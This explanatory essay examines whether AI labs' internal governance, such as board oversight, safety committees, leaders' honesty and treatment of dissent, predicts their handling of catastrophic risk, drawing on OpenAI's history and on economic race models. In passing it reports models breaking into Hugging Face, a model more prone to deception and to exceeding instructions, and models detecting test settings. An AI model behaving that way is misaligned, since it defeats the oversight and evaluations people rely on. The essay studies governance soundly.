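# Whether the Internal Governance of AI Labs Predicts How They Manage Catastrophic Risk

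## What internal governance and catastrophic risk management mean

People who follow AI companies disagree about whether a company's internal governance predicts how it will manage catastrophic risk. Internal governance is how a company makes, checks and contests decisions. It includes the board, committees, reporting lines and policies, and how leaders treat them. Catastrophic risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death or damage on a comparable scale. Risk management is what a company does to find, measure, reduce and report such risks, as opposed to what it says about them.

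Outsiders see little of the risk management itself. Companies run most of their safety tests in private, choose which results to publish, and decide internally whether a model is safe enough to release. Even whether a safety team exists can be hard to establish, which makes its work difficult to judge. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

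Other conduct is easier to see. Boards dismiss chief executives, as OpenAI's did with Sam Altman in 2023, safety researchers quit or lose their jobs, and companies change their commitments. Observers use these events to infer decisions they cannot see, and the dispute is over whether those inferences are sound.

### The bodies that make and check safety decisions

A company's board of directors hires and fires the chief executive and has the final say over the business. Some boards give safety questions to a safety committee, a few directors who review how the company tests and releases its models. The company may also have an internal safety advisory group below the board, in which senior staff read the test results and recommend what to do. Safety oversight is the power of any such body, inside or outside the company, to see safety information and stop or change a decision.

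Directors are part-time and depend on managers for much of what they know. To address this, Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposes a team that checks the company's risk management and reports directly to the board, independently of senior management. Banks and most listed companies already have such teams. The team could also take reports from whistleblowers. Schuett concedes that it adds friction and that senior managers can capture it.

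A whistleblowing channel gives staff a protected way to report a safety problem. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists an emergency alert system, a general forum for concerns, and an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the company's safety policy. Internal dissent is broader than whistleblowing and covers any staff objection to a company's safety decisions, whether raised inside or outside the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, for example, three dismissed safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, addressed an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies.

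A safety framework is a company's published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Some frameworks contain a pause pledge, a promise to stop developing or releasing a model if it reaches set danger thresholds without adequate safeguards. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine include conditions for halting a release and eight for halting development. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), most risk management of this kind remains voluntary, although a few jurisdictions have begun to write parts of it into law.

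METR is an independent evaluator, an outside organization that tests a company's models or inspects its safety practices. How much an evaluator learns depends heavily on the access a company grants. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers how the company selects external reviewers for its risk reports, how much access they get, and when they get it.

### Who can stop a release at OpenAI

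OpenAI has published enough for an outsider to trace a decision from start to finish, at least on paper. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff test new models for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, uses the results to judge whether the model has crossed a threshold. "High" means that the model significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" means that it opens a new route. The group then judges whether the planned safeguards are good enough. It can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes.

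The group cannot block a decision. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and may do so without the group's participation. OpenAI says the group has no ability to "filibuster." The company's leadership also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and chooses its chair.

The board can overrule the chief executive. Its Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse those decisions. The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. A memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) as part of a corporate restructuring gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a release even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Its chair may attend meetings of the business's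 board but may not be a member of that board. On safety and security matters, the directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, not the financial interests of shareholders.

At OpenAI, either the chief executive or the directors can stop a release. Anyone else who wants to stop one has to persuade the chief executive or the directors. An employee can ask for a summary of the test results and file a concern. An outside evaluator can test a model if OpenAI decides the release warrants it and a suitable tester is available.

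Some of these powers are more durable than others. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* in August 2026, so the details of the internal procedure may change. The California memorandum ends only if both parties consent in writing, and OpenAI's nonprofit must notify the Attorney General before any material change to the committee's authority. But these powers protect people only if the committee uses them, and neither document can show how hard it presses managers in practice.

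Other companies divide the power differently. Anthropic can argue, as part of its case for going ahead with a model, that the model adds little to the danger already present in the industry. If it does, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, must both approve, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

### What managing catastrophic risk involves

Companies do not agree on how large a harm must be to count as catastrophic, and OpenAI itself uses two definitions. The *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as "severe" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to explain how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. This document sets a much lower threshold, and the risks it covers include any single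 incident in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

The day-to-day work is similar under either definition. The table shows its main parts and how much of each an outsider can normally observe.

| Activity | What the company does | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Measures, for example, whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon | Results the company publishes, sometimes with redactions |
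| Safeguards | Trains models to refuse, watches for misuse, limits who gets access | Failures that users and researchers discover |
| Security | Encrypts the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and restricts access to them | Certificates, and thefts that become public |
| Monitoring of internal use | Confines models during research and watches what they do when staff use them | Very little, unless an evaluator gets inside |
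| Incident response | Detects a problem, contains it, finds the cause and reports it | Incidents the company discloses or others notice |
| Delay | Holds back or abandons a model | Announced delays, but rarely the ones managers considered and rejected |

Internal monitoring is important despite its low visibility, because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes keeping models in sealed test environments during research and monitoring them closely once staff begin to use them. Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%, and this expense gives managers an ongoing reason to want less of it.

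OpenAI's Astra models are an example of how these activities connect. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. After such a result, the 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. People still have to decide whether those safeguards are sufficient, and the quality of governance could affect that decision.

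Later that month OpenAI dropped the planned October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). It was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more inclined to exceed its instructions when pursuing a task. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (2026), Jackson credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company should not be the one to make it.

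### Three claims that people run together

The claim that governance predicts risk management can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The structure claim is that companies with formal arrangements, such as a safety committee, an audit team and clear decision rules, will manage catastrophic risk better than companies without them. Fan and Nguyen rely on a similar claim when they propose that corporate law should require AI startups to have a board-level safety committee.

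The conduct claim is about how leaders treat oversight and dissent. Two companies can have identical committees, but in one the chief executive gives directors the full test results, while in the other the directors learn of a problem from the newspapers. This claim includes safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that decide whether people report hazards and whether managers act on them.

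The character claim is the broadest, holding that a leader who is generally devious or reckless will be so about catastrophic risk too. Its supporters can therefore cite ordinary governance disputes, which are conflicts over control, money, strategy or personality that do not themselves concern safety information or safety decisions. For example, a chief executive's misleading the board about a share sale bears on the character claim, while misleading it about a safety review bears directly on the conduct claim, because that deception has already damaged oversight.

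Published ratings tend to give more weight to structure than to culture. The Future of Life Institute's July 2025 criteria for risk governance list structures such as a risk committee, a risk officer and an internal audit team separately from culture, which covers the tone leaders set, attitudes to risk and the freedom to speak up. Culture counts for 10% of the governance grade. This may be because it is much easier to confirm that a committee exists than to find out whether staff are afraid to raise concerns with it.

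Some insiders put little weight on governance structure. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in September 2026. *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) describes the move as neither an endorsement nor a criticism of the company's safety practices, and asks the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results."

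### What "predicts" requires

A sign is informative only if it turns up more often in one kind of company than in the other. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = (how often the sign occurs in companies that manage risk badly) ÷ (how often it occurs in companies that manage risk well)

An observer multiplies the prior odds by the ratio to get the new odds, so a ratio of 1 means the sign carries no information. Suppose someone thinks there is a one-in-three chance that a company manages catastrophic risk badly, which is odds of 1 to 2. The company then fires a researcher who objected to a release. If 60% of companies that manage the risk badly do this, and 20% of those that manage it well do, the ratio is 3. The odds become 3 to 2, and the probability rises from 33% to 60%. But if 50% of the companies that manage it well also do this, because fast-growing firms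 fire people for many reasons, the ratio is only 1.2 and the probability rises to about 38%.

These percentages are invented, but they show where the disagreement lies. A dramatic event at a company with poor safety practices proves little until someone has also counted such events at companies with good ones. The same arithmetic applies to formal structure. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain some provision for accountability, so having one does not distinguish any of those companies from the others. A boardroom crisis, the resignations that follow and the lawsuit a year later may also all stem from a single event, so an observer cannot simply multiply their ratios as if they were independent evidence.

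A useful sign must also add to what people already know. Company size is an obvious confounder, a third factor that affects both governance and risk management and makes them appear linked even if neither affects the other. A large company can afford both a well-staffed board committee and a big testing team. A fair test would compare companies of similar size with similar published safety practices, to see whether the governance sign still distinguishes those that manage catastrophic risk better from those that manage it worse.

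Finally, the outcome has to come after the sign. Raters who already know about a scandal may also mark down a company's testing, because of the halo effect, in which a general impression affects every separate score. The outcome can also cause the sign. OpenAI was rewriting its framework after its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A study that treated the rewrite as a sign and the breach as its outcome would get the order of events wrong.

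### Why every test needs a substitute outcome

No AI system has caused a catastrophe, so researchers cannot measure that outcome directly. Waiting for one would be slow and unreliable, since a badly run company might go years without a disaster through luck. Researchers must therefore measure a substitute for catastrophe.

The possible measures of catastrophic risk management vary in quality. A published safety framework is weak evidence because it records what a company intends to do. The thoroughness of a company's testing is a more direct measure, but passing a test means less than it used to. Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. A decision to withhold a finished model is stronger evidence because it costs the company revenue. Such decisions are rare, though, and a company can get credit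 for one only after it has built a troubling model.

Counting the incidents a company has disclosed can be a badly misleading way to measure how it manages catastrophic risk, because a company that monitors its models closely and reports what it finds will have more incidents on record than one that does not look. How quickly a company noticed a problem, whom it told and whether it fixed the cause are better measures.

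## The argument that leaders' treatment of oversight and dissent is a warning sign

A company's defenses against catastrophe include staff who can object to its decisions and oversight bodies that can block them. Leaders can weaken those defenses years before any model is dangerous enough to test them. Some observers therefore see it as an early warning about how a company will manage catastrophic risk when its leaders mislead the board or drive out a critic. Most of these observers are thinking of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

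### Who makes the argument

Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two of the four directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023, wrote in The Economist that his behavior had "undermined the board's oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols" (Toner and McCauley, 2024, *AI Firms Mustn't Govern Themselves, Say Ex-Members of OpenAI's Board*). Directors who joined later reject their account. Toner and McCauley also argued that if any company could have governed itself while building advanced AI safely, it was OpenAI, and that their time there persuaded them that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*).

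Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance team until April 2024, said he quit after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI," according to Gizmodo. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Kokotajlo later co-signed a letter to California's governor. According to The Decoder, its signers no longer trusted OpenAI to develop AI "safely, honestly, and responsibly." He had earlier risked nearly $2 million of his equity by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. That is good evidence that he believed his forecast about OpenAI, though he could still be wrong.

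Two nonprofit watchdogs, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, make a broader case in *The OpenAI Files* (2025). It covers OpenAI's restructuring, conflicts of interest, transparency and safety, and Altman's integrity, and it calls for leaders "carefully vetted for integrity." The two groups differ on how much the material proves. The Tech Oversight Project's director accuses OpenAI's leaders of "putting lives at risk" in *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), a press release that counts more than 200 sources. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project describes the work as an archive and leaves the conclusions to readers in The Verge's *The 'OpenAI Files' will help you understand how Sam Altman's company works* (2025).

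The 200 sources overlap more than the total suggests. *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns* (Nolan, 2025) notes that the press had already published much of the material. The criticisms of Altman by two former executives, Mira Murati and Ilya Sutskever, come from the same article in The Atlantic. The compilation also covers only OpenAI, so it offers no comparison with other companies.

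Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz spoke to more than 100 people for an investigation of Sam Altman that The New Yorker published in April 2026. In an interview for WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*, they say they found a long pattern of small acts rather than a single damning one. Their examples range from a boast about table tennis, which Altman says was probably a joke, to an allegation that he deceived colleagues about a product's safety testing requirements. Farrow says Altman's dismissal raised the question of whether AI executives need "an elevated level of integrity." Some critics they interviewed consider Altman dangerous, while others see only bad management. Farrow does not think Altman is a villain and thinks the behavior very likely comes from a dislike of conflict.

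These versions of the argument draw on at least five mechanisms. Each needs different assumptions, so an observer can accept one and reject another.

### A misled board cannot act

A board or safety group can act only on what it knows. Managers run the tests, write the summaries and propose the agenda. If they leave out a problem, the directors have no reason to ask about it, so they approve the plan or never discuss it. The directors still have the legal power to stop a release, and to outsiders the oversight still appears to work.

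Suppose managers tell a committee about only half of all dangerous releases, and the committee stops 90% of those it hears about. It then stops 45% of the total. A stricter committee could stop at most 50%.

Toner, as reported by Hetzner, describes something similar at OpenAI. She says Altman withheld and misrepresented information for years, and that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. He always had an innocent-sounding explanation, so the directors took no action for a long time. Eventually all four concluded that they could not believe what he told them. After that, even his accurate reports would have been of little use to the board.

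This mechanism does not depend on a leader's character or motives. If a chief executive hides safety results, oversight of those results has failed. An executive who gives each audience a reassuring account in order to please it can do as much damage as one who sets out to deceive.

The danger is smaller when directors have other sources of information. An internal audit team of the kind Schuett proposes, or an independent evaluator with its own access, could tell them what the chief executive leaves out.

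### The same people decide under the same pressures

The chief executive who decides how much to tell the board about a deal also decides whether a model is ready, and investors, launch dates and competitors influence both decisions. A chief executive who gave in to commercial pressure by not consulting the board may give in again when deciding whether to delay a release. The earlier conduct may show how strongly the people in charge respond to pressure, even if it does not cause the later failure.

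The inference assumes that leaders handle catastrophic risk the way they handle oversight and dissent, and they may not. A leader might skip a consultation to save time on a routine launch, yet stop at once if a test result pointed to mass casualties. Altman maintains that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026). OpenAI's decision later that month to drop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra gives his claim some support.

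Pressure also does little to distinguish companies if they all face it. Toner and McCauley blame profit incentives, which affect OpenAI's competitors too. Former OpenAI safety lead Steven Adler says in Fortune (2025) that rivals who cut corners push everyone to speed up. If they are right, OpenAI's troubles may be better evidence about the industry than about OpenAI.

### Departures reduce resistance

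When staff who object to a decision resign or lose their jobs, those who remain are likely to be people who minded less or who have learned that objecting can hurt their careers. The next questionable decision meets less resistance. Managers also hear fewer warnings, so even a leader who wants to know about problems may find out too late.

Headcount is a poor measure of what a safety team has lost, because a few departures can greatly reduce the chance that anyone objects to a flawed release. In an invented example, ten people review such a release. Four are outspoken, and each has a 50% chance of objecting. The other six each have a 5% chance. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one person objects is about 95%. Without the four outspoken reviewers, it falls to about 26%.

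This kind of selection can occur without bad intent and even if character isn't stable, but only if the company leaves the vacancies empty or fills them with more compliant people. The evidence from OpenAI is mixed. Fortune (2024) lists both heads of the team that worked on controlling superintelligent AI among the departures, and one of them, Jan Leike, went to Anthropic, a competitor. But Christiano has since joined OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee.

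Formal protections address only part of the problem. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* gives staff a channel for AI safety concerns and prohibits retaliation. This may protect employees who speak up, but it will not stop them from leaving once they have given up on being heard. OpenAI's exit agreements also once threatened the equity of former employees who criticized the company. Altman says OpenAI never took back anyone's equity and should never have had the clause.

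### Safety frameworks leave the hard judgments to executives

No safety framework can settle every hard case in advance. Under OpenAI's rules, someone has to decide whether a model "significantly" increases a risk and whether the planned safeguards are good enough. The test results may be ambiguous, and most of the people who understand them work for the company. An executive acting in bad faith could therefore approve a dangerous model without clearly breaking a written rule. Bengio and colleagues find that, before a release, there is no established way to check a developer's judgment that the risk is acceptable.

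Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, asks in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth* if readers would want Altman to decide alone whether to release a model that could enable a massive bioweapon or cyberattack. Altman has less formal power than this question implies, because the Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, though only if it learns of the danger.

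OpenAI's newer promises leave similar room for judgment. Its chief scientist called for stronger safeguards in a September 2026 essay, *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026). According to a 2026 post by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, also titled *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki commits OpenAI to withholding further scaling of its models "as needed." Someone at OpenAI would have to decide when that was. Pachocki also wants international coordination to enforce formal safety standards, which would depend less on executives' good faith.

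A leader's good faith matters, but outsiders have trouble detecting it. The best evidence would be the leader's past decisions on borderline safety results, which companies rarely publish. Observers instead rely on what they can see, such as how the leader treated the board in a dispute about money. In doing so, they assume that a leader who is honest in one setting will be honest in another.

### Overriding a check pays more as models become more valuable

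A company loses more money when a check delays a model worth billions of dollars than when it delays a minor product, so the temptation to override the check grows with the model's value, even if the check gets no stronger. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind write in their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and that special governance structures are not enough to change this. *The OpenAI Files* raises concerns about OpenAI's plan to remove a cap that had limited investors' profits to 100 times their investment. Without the cap, investors would lose more if a very profitable model were delayed.

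Bad conduct at low stakes is more informative than good conduct if leaders override a check whenever the gain outweighs some personal deterrent, such as the risk of a scandal or a bad conscience. A leader who overrides a check for a small gain has shown that the deterrent is weak, and will presumably do it again for a larger gain. A leader who respects the check when little is at stake has revealed much less, because there was hardly any temptation to override it.

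The model treats the personal consequences of deception as fixed, but they probably vary with the stakes. A leader who misleads directors about a minor product risks an awkward meeting, while hiding evidence that an AI model could kill thousands of people risks prison. Someone may tell small lies freely just because the consequences are so minor. But high stakes can also weaken restraint. In the WNYC Studios interview, Marantz suggests that leaders who see the AI race as existential may think anything is worth doing to win it.

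### How far character carries from one situation to another

The arguments from discretion and rising stakes hold only if leaders' behavior in visible disputes predicts how they will handle a dangerous model. Psychologists have debated for nearly a century how well behavior in one situation predicts behavior in another.

In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. Dishonesty in one setting was only weakly related to dishonesty in another, with an average correlation of about 0.2. Walter Mischel reviewed decades of similar research in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) and found that measures of personality seldom correlated above 0.3 with what people did in a particular situation. He concluded that psychologists had put too much faith in broad traits.

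Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that single acts are unreliable evidence about a person. When he averaged people's behavior over many days, correlations that had been below 0.3 often rose above 0.8. In 1983 David Funder and Daniel Ozer added that situations were not very powerful predictors either. They converted the results of several famous experiments on situational pressure into correlations and got values of about 0.4.

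Epstein's reply helps Farrow and Marantz, whose case rests on a pattern. But averaging past behavior helps less when the aim is to predict one decision. If any two of a person's acts have a correlation of r, the average of n past acts has this correlation with a single future act:

r√n ÷ √(1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0.2, the average of 25 past acts has a correlation of about 0.42 with the next one. Even with an unlimited number of past acts, the correlation would be only about 0.45. If the sign and the outcome each occur half the time, a correlation of 0.45 gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.6. Seeing the sign would then raise an observer's suspicion of a company from one in three to about 57%. A single act, with a correlation of 0.2, would raise it to 43%.

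Most risk management, though, consists of hundreds of choices about staffing, testing and monitoring rather than one decision. On the same assumptions, the average of 25 past acts correlates at about 0.86 with the average of 25 future ones. A leader's general habits may therefore predict the routine quality of safety work fairly well, but predict a single momentous release decision poorly.

These calculations assume that all acts are equally related, but Mischel's later research suggests otherwise. Mischel and Philip Peake found that college students' conscientiousness was fairly consistent when the same situation recurred, but the correlation between different situations was only about 0.1. Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright later observed children at a summer camp and found stable patterns of behavior that depended on the situation. One child might regularly become aggressive when other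 children teased him but not when an adult scolded him, while another did the reverse.

For AI companies, this favors evidence from situations similar to the one being predicted. A chief executive's conduct in earlier safety reviews should be a better guide to the next review than general office dishonesty. The alleged deception over safety testing is therefore highly relevant, if true, and the table tennis story is barely relevant. But these studies mostly involved children and students, and executives with billions of dollars at stake may behave differently.

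### Screening executives like people with access to nuclear weapons

Michael Watkins, a professor of leadership at the business school IMD, argues that character should help determine who makes decisions about AI. In *Decisions about the future of AI shouldn't be made by "dark personalities"* (2023), which IMD published days after Altman's dismissal, he compares AI leaders to people with access to weapons of mass destruction, whom the US military screens for psychological fitness. He draws on research on chief executives with "dark" traits, including narcissism, manipulativeness and overconfident risk-taking, which sometimes help a company and sometimes harm it. A failed gamble at an ordinary technology firm mainly hurts the firm and its investors, but one at an AI company could hurt everyone, so Watkins thinks traits that investors tolerate elsewhere are unacceptable at AI companies.

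Watkins offers an illustrative questionnaire and claims that its first three sections, on impulse control, mistrust and lack of empathy, would exclude leaders with dark traits. Many successful founders, including careful ones, could truthfully agree with the item "I am a risk-taker," so it would do little to separate good risk managers from bad. Candidates would also have a strong incentive to lie. Watkins points out that trained psychologists carry out the real assessments, but a candidate might mislead an interviewer too. Farrow, for example, describes Altman as skilled at working out what people want and telling them he wants the same.

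The nuclear comparison also supports screening less than it first appears to. The US military screens the people who handle nuclear weapons, but it also requires two people to be present for critical tasks in case the screening fails. It does not screen the president, who has sole authority to order a nuclear attack and whose position is closer to a chief executive's than a weapons handler's is.

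David Robinson, a former safety lead at OpenAI, prefers nuclear power as a model for AI safety. He calls for "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" in releasing advanced models (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*). Robinson is no less worried than Watkins, and warns that AI may soon become uncontrollable and destroy humanity (Digital Journal, 2026, *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*). But layered safeguards can work even when one person is reckless, as long as that person cannot switch off the other layers.

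### What research on AI companies has found

There is little research on how leaders affect AI risk management. Bengio and colleagues give the subject one paragraph in the *International AI Safety Report*. They state that organizational culture, leadership structure and incentives affect risk management, and cite one study. They then add, without a citation, that leadership commitment and incentives are often relevant to how risk policies work in practice.

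*Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2020), the study they cite, draws on interviews with people working on responsible AI in industry. It describes common obstacles, what made the work effective, and which organizational structures helped or hindered it. The study uses practitioners' opinions of what works as a substitute for measured outcomes. Those opinions are useful for finding plausible mechanisms, but they are a weak test of prediction because the researchers did not follow companies to see which ones later managed risk better. The study also covered accountability in AI products generally, and it was done before AI companies began publishing safety frameworks for catastrophic risk in 2023.

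## The argument that governance disputes say little about catastrophic risk

Skeptics of the warning-sign argument doubt that the disputes outsiders hear about reveal much about how a company handles catastrophic risk, though they do not defend leaders who hide test results. Their four main objections concern how common such disputes are, what they are about, how much freedom leaders have, and which disputes become public. Each is a separate reason to expect a likelihood ratio close to 1.

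### Founders and boards fall out often

*The Founder's Dilemma* (Wasserman, 2011) analyzed 212 American start-ups from the late 1990s and early 2000s. Half of the founders were no longer chief executive by the time their companies were three years old, and fewer than a quarter led their company's stock market listing. In a later talk, *When Founders are Replaced* (2012), Wasserman said that boards had initiated 73% of the replacements.

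Founders are sometimes replaced because their company is succeeding. Wasserman found that founders were more likely to lose the CEO job after finishing a product or raising money, because the company outgrows their skills and new investors join the board. Chen (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, proposed that replacement is most likely at the worst- and best-performing companies, and data on 4,172 Danish start-ups fit this prediction. Companies that replaced their founder were much more likely to fail, but those that survived grew considerably faster. A founder's departure alone therefore doesn't show whether a company is doing well or badly.

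Research on American start-ups shows how easily people can misread such an event. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2017) found that about 15% of 11,929 venture-backed companies had replaced at least one founder, and that those companies were less likely than the rest to go public or be sold. But investors may replace founders because a company is already in trouble. To separate cause from effect, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 states' laws on non-compete agreements, which can stop executives from joining a rival. Where these agreements became harder to enforce, investors could hire replacements more easily, so they replaced more founders for reasons unrelated to the company's health. Those replacements made a successful listing or sale more likely.

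All these studies measure commercial success or survival, which is a poor proxy for how well a company manages catastrophic risk. A company can make its investors rich while testing its models badly. The studies are more useful as evidence of how common such upheavals are.

Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026) reported that six of xAI's twelve founders had left by February. By late March, all eleven of Musk's co-founders had gone, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). SpaceX had bought xAI in February at a valuation of $250 billion, so some of the co-founders may have left for reasons unrelated to safety.

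Defenders of the warning-sign argument can reply that founders now lose their jobs less often. *Risk-Seeking Governance* (Broughman and Wansley, 2023) cites data on companies that first raised venture capital between 2004 and 2014. About 15% replaced the founder with an outside chief executive within four years, compared with 40% within 40 months in a study from the mid-1990s.

A high base rate also limits how informative a sign can be, though it doesn't make the sign worthless. Suppose that one company in three manages catastrophic risk badly, and that half of all companies have a boardroom dispute. Even if every company that manages the risk badly has a dispute, a quarter of the others must have one too. A dispute is then at most four times as likely at a company that manages the risk badly as at one that manages it well (a likelihood ratio of 4). If only 15% of companies have a dispute,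 there is no such limit, because all the disputes could be at companies that manage the risk badly.

Founder replacement is also too broad a category. It is routine for a board to replace a founder who cannot manage 500 people. OpenAI's directors had a more specific complaint in 2023, when they concluded that they could not believe their chief executive, and figures on founder replacement do not show how common that complaint is.

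### A quarrel about control may not concern safety

Even a serious dispute may have nothing to do with dangerous models. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, describes Elon Musk's hostile $97 billion bid for control of OpenAI. The bid concerned who would own the company and was not evidence of how thoroughly OpenAI tests for biological weapons risks. The same may be true of Altman's dismissal. Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI afterward, and the law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the dismissal, both said that a disagreement over safety was not the reason the board acted.

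But directors who have caught a chief executive misleading them about a share sale have reason to doubt the next safety report too, especially if they cannot check it with anyone else.

The stated grounds for a dispute can also be misleading. Directors may dismiss a chief executive on the charge they can best prove, even if something else worries them more. Jacobin's *The Hollow Crown of ChatGPT's Head Honcho* recounts the opening of The New Yorker's investigation, in which Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, doubts that Altman should have his "finger on the button" of an AI more intelligent than humans. At least one director therefore seems to have had catastrophic risk in mind. Conversely, someone who wants control of a company may talk about safety because that sounds better than admitting ambition.

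### Competition may push every leader to the same choices

Jacobin argues that Altman's rise or fall matters little because the AI sector will demand scale and speed "no matter who wears the industry crown." Musk described this pressure when he told xAI staff in February, "If you are moving faster, you will be the leader," as quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026).

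*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) turns this idea into an economic model. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of building AGI first, while safety makes a catastrophe less likely but slows the firm down. The model assumes that being first is enormously valuable and that a catastrophe hurts every firm, whichever one causes it. If more firms share the same total resources, each devotes a larger fraction of its portion to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

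Once the number of firms passes a critical level, they race to build AGI even though they expect it to leave them worse off, and even if none of their leaders is reckless or dishonest. Suppose, for example, that the winner gains $100 billion if AGI goes well, a catastrophe costs every firm $150 billion, and the two outcomes are equally likely. On average, the winner loses $25 billion. But a firm that drops out while its rivals continue loses $75 billion on average, because the catastrophe would hit it anyway. Each firm therefore does better by racing, although all would do better if nobody raced.

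Competition can also make the race less reckless. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three economists work, explains that a firm can lead its rivals to slow down by convincingly committing to caution. A publicly funded project that puts safety first can have a similar effect, even though it adds a competitor. Extra resources can also reduce the danger when there are few firms, because each can then spend more on safety as well as speed, but they increase the danger when the number of firms is above the critical number.

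Internal governance matters even in this model, because a lab benefits when its rivals believe its commitments. Rivals have little reason to slow down in response to a lab's promise if its chief executive has broken earlier promises or its board cannot enforce new ones.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much one company's restraint could achieve. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. With three companies racing, the period lasts 18 months, but a common limit on research would lengthen this to 69 months. In the main scenario, the limit cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. Gan takes the 75% from another group's scenario, so these figures are not forecasts. If only one company slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and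 the risk falls much less.

Safety work also reduces the risk in Gan's model. If every company raises the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, even though the race continues. Internal governance can affect that share, but in this model a common limit on speed reduces the risk far more.

Economists disagree about whether the risk of catastrophe can restrain a race between AI firms. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that it cannot, however large the catastrophe. A catastrophe would harm a firm whether it won or lost the race, so the harm cancels out when the firm compares winning with losing. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a different result with a model in which two firms watch each other's progress and can change speed at any time. In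 the model, the risk depends on how far the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of safety research, so that firm can reduce the risk by pausing.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms race when the risk is low and keep pace with safety research when it is high enough that racing is no longer stable. In between, both outcomes are stable, so firms with the same incentives could end up in either. Which one they reach may depend partly on whether their leaders trust each other. Restraint is also harder to sustain in the model when firms can hide new capabilities for a time. A chief executive with a reputation for concealment could therefore make rivals less willing to hold back.

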